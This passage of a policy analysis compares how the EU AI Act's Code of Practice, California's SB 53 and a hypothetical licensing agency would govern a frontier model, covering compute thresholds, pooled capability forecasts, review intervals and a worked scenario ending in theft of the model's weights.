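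The Code puts some of this burden on the original developer, whose safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by further training, given how the developer releases the model. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from the duties for systemic risk. However, the Code drops its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one already free to download. This is sensible if "less capable" refers to the dangerous ability, because a model could be weaker in general than the free one and still be better at virology.

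The compute line needs revising. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in July 2025, while the Code's drafters had assumed only 5 to 15 developers would be covered. One developer can have several models, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but the drafters expected hundreds of such models within a few years. The Commission can change the figure without a new Act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature.

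The Code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the Code. A two-year interval suits the definitions, because developers need to rely on them, but it is far too long for tests that models can saturate within a year.

### Pooled forecasts

Under the Code, a developer must estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and draw on combined forecasts made with other developers. The Commission's taskforce of signatories took up forecasting on 27 March 2026.

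Such forecasts would help most with security, which takes a long time to build. Pooling them also makes it easier for companies to be frank, since none has to announce alone that its next model may be dangerous.

The regulator needs to know the probability that at least one developer will reach the next biology tier, because one dangerous model is enough to cause harm. Suppose each of five developers gives itself a 20% chance of reaching that tier within a year. The average forecast is 20%, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer gets there is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The true figure is probably lower, because developers use similar methods and chips and so will tend to succeed or fail together. The AI Office should therefore collect the separate estimates as well as the average, and compare them afterwards with what happened.

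### One model under three regimes

Suppose a developer with $800 million in revenue reserves enough chips on 1 March to train a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has signed the EU Code and plans to release the model in California and Europe on 1 September. By 31 July, its testers can't rule out that the model would help novices make a known biological agent. They also find that it persuades people slightly better than professional canvassers. The last column assumes a licensing agency that takes 60 days to decide.

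| Stage | California's SB 53 | EU Act and Code | Licensing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved, 1 March | No notice to the state; a published framework once training begins | Notice to the Commission by 15 March; framework settled by 12 April | Perhaps a licence to train |
| Tests finished, 31 July | The developer applies its own biology threshold; the persuasion result has no legal effect | The developer applies its own tiers for both abilities, with a safety margin | The developer applies for approval |
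| Planned release, 1 September | Goes ahead with a public report | Goes ahead if the developer finds the remaining risk acceptable; Model Report to the AI Office | No release before 29 September |
| Lasting duty | The safeguards its framework promises | Safeguards that keep the risk acceptable; the Commission can demand more | Whatever the licence requires |

In November, thieves copy the weights. The Code gives the developer five days to report the theft after learning of it. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the developer may not have to report it to California until someone has used the copy to hurt people. A licensing agency could stop the developer's sales by suspending its licence, but the thieves could still use the weights.
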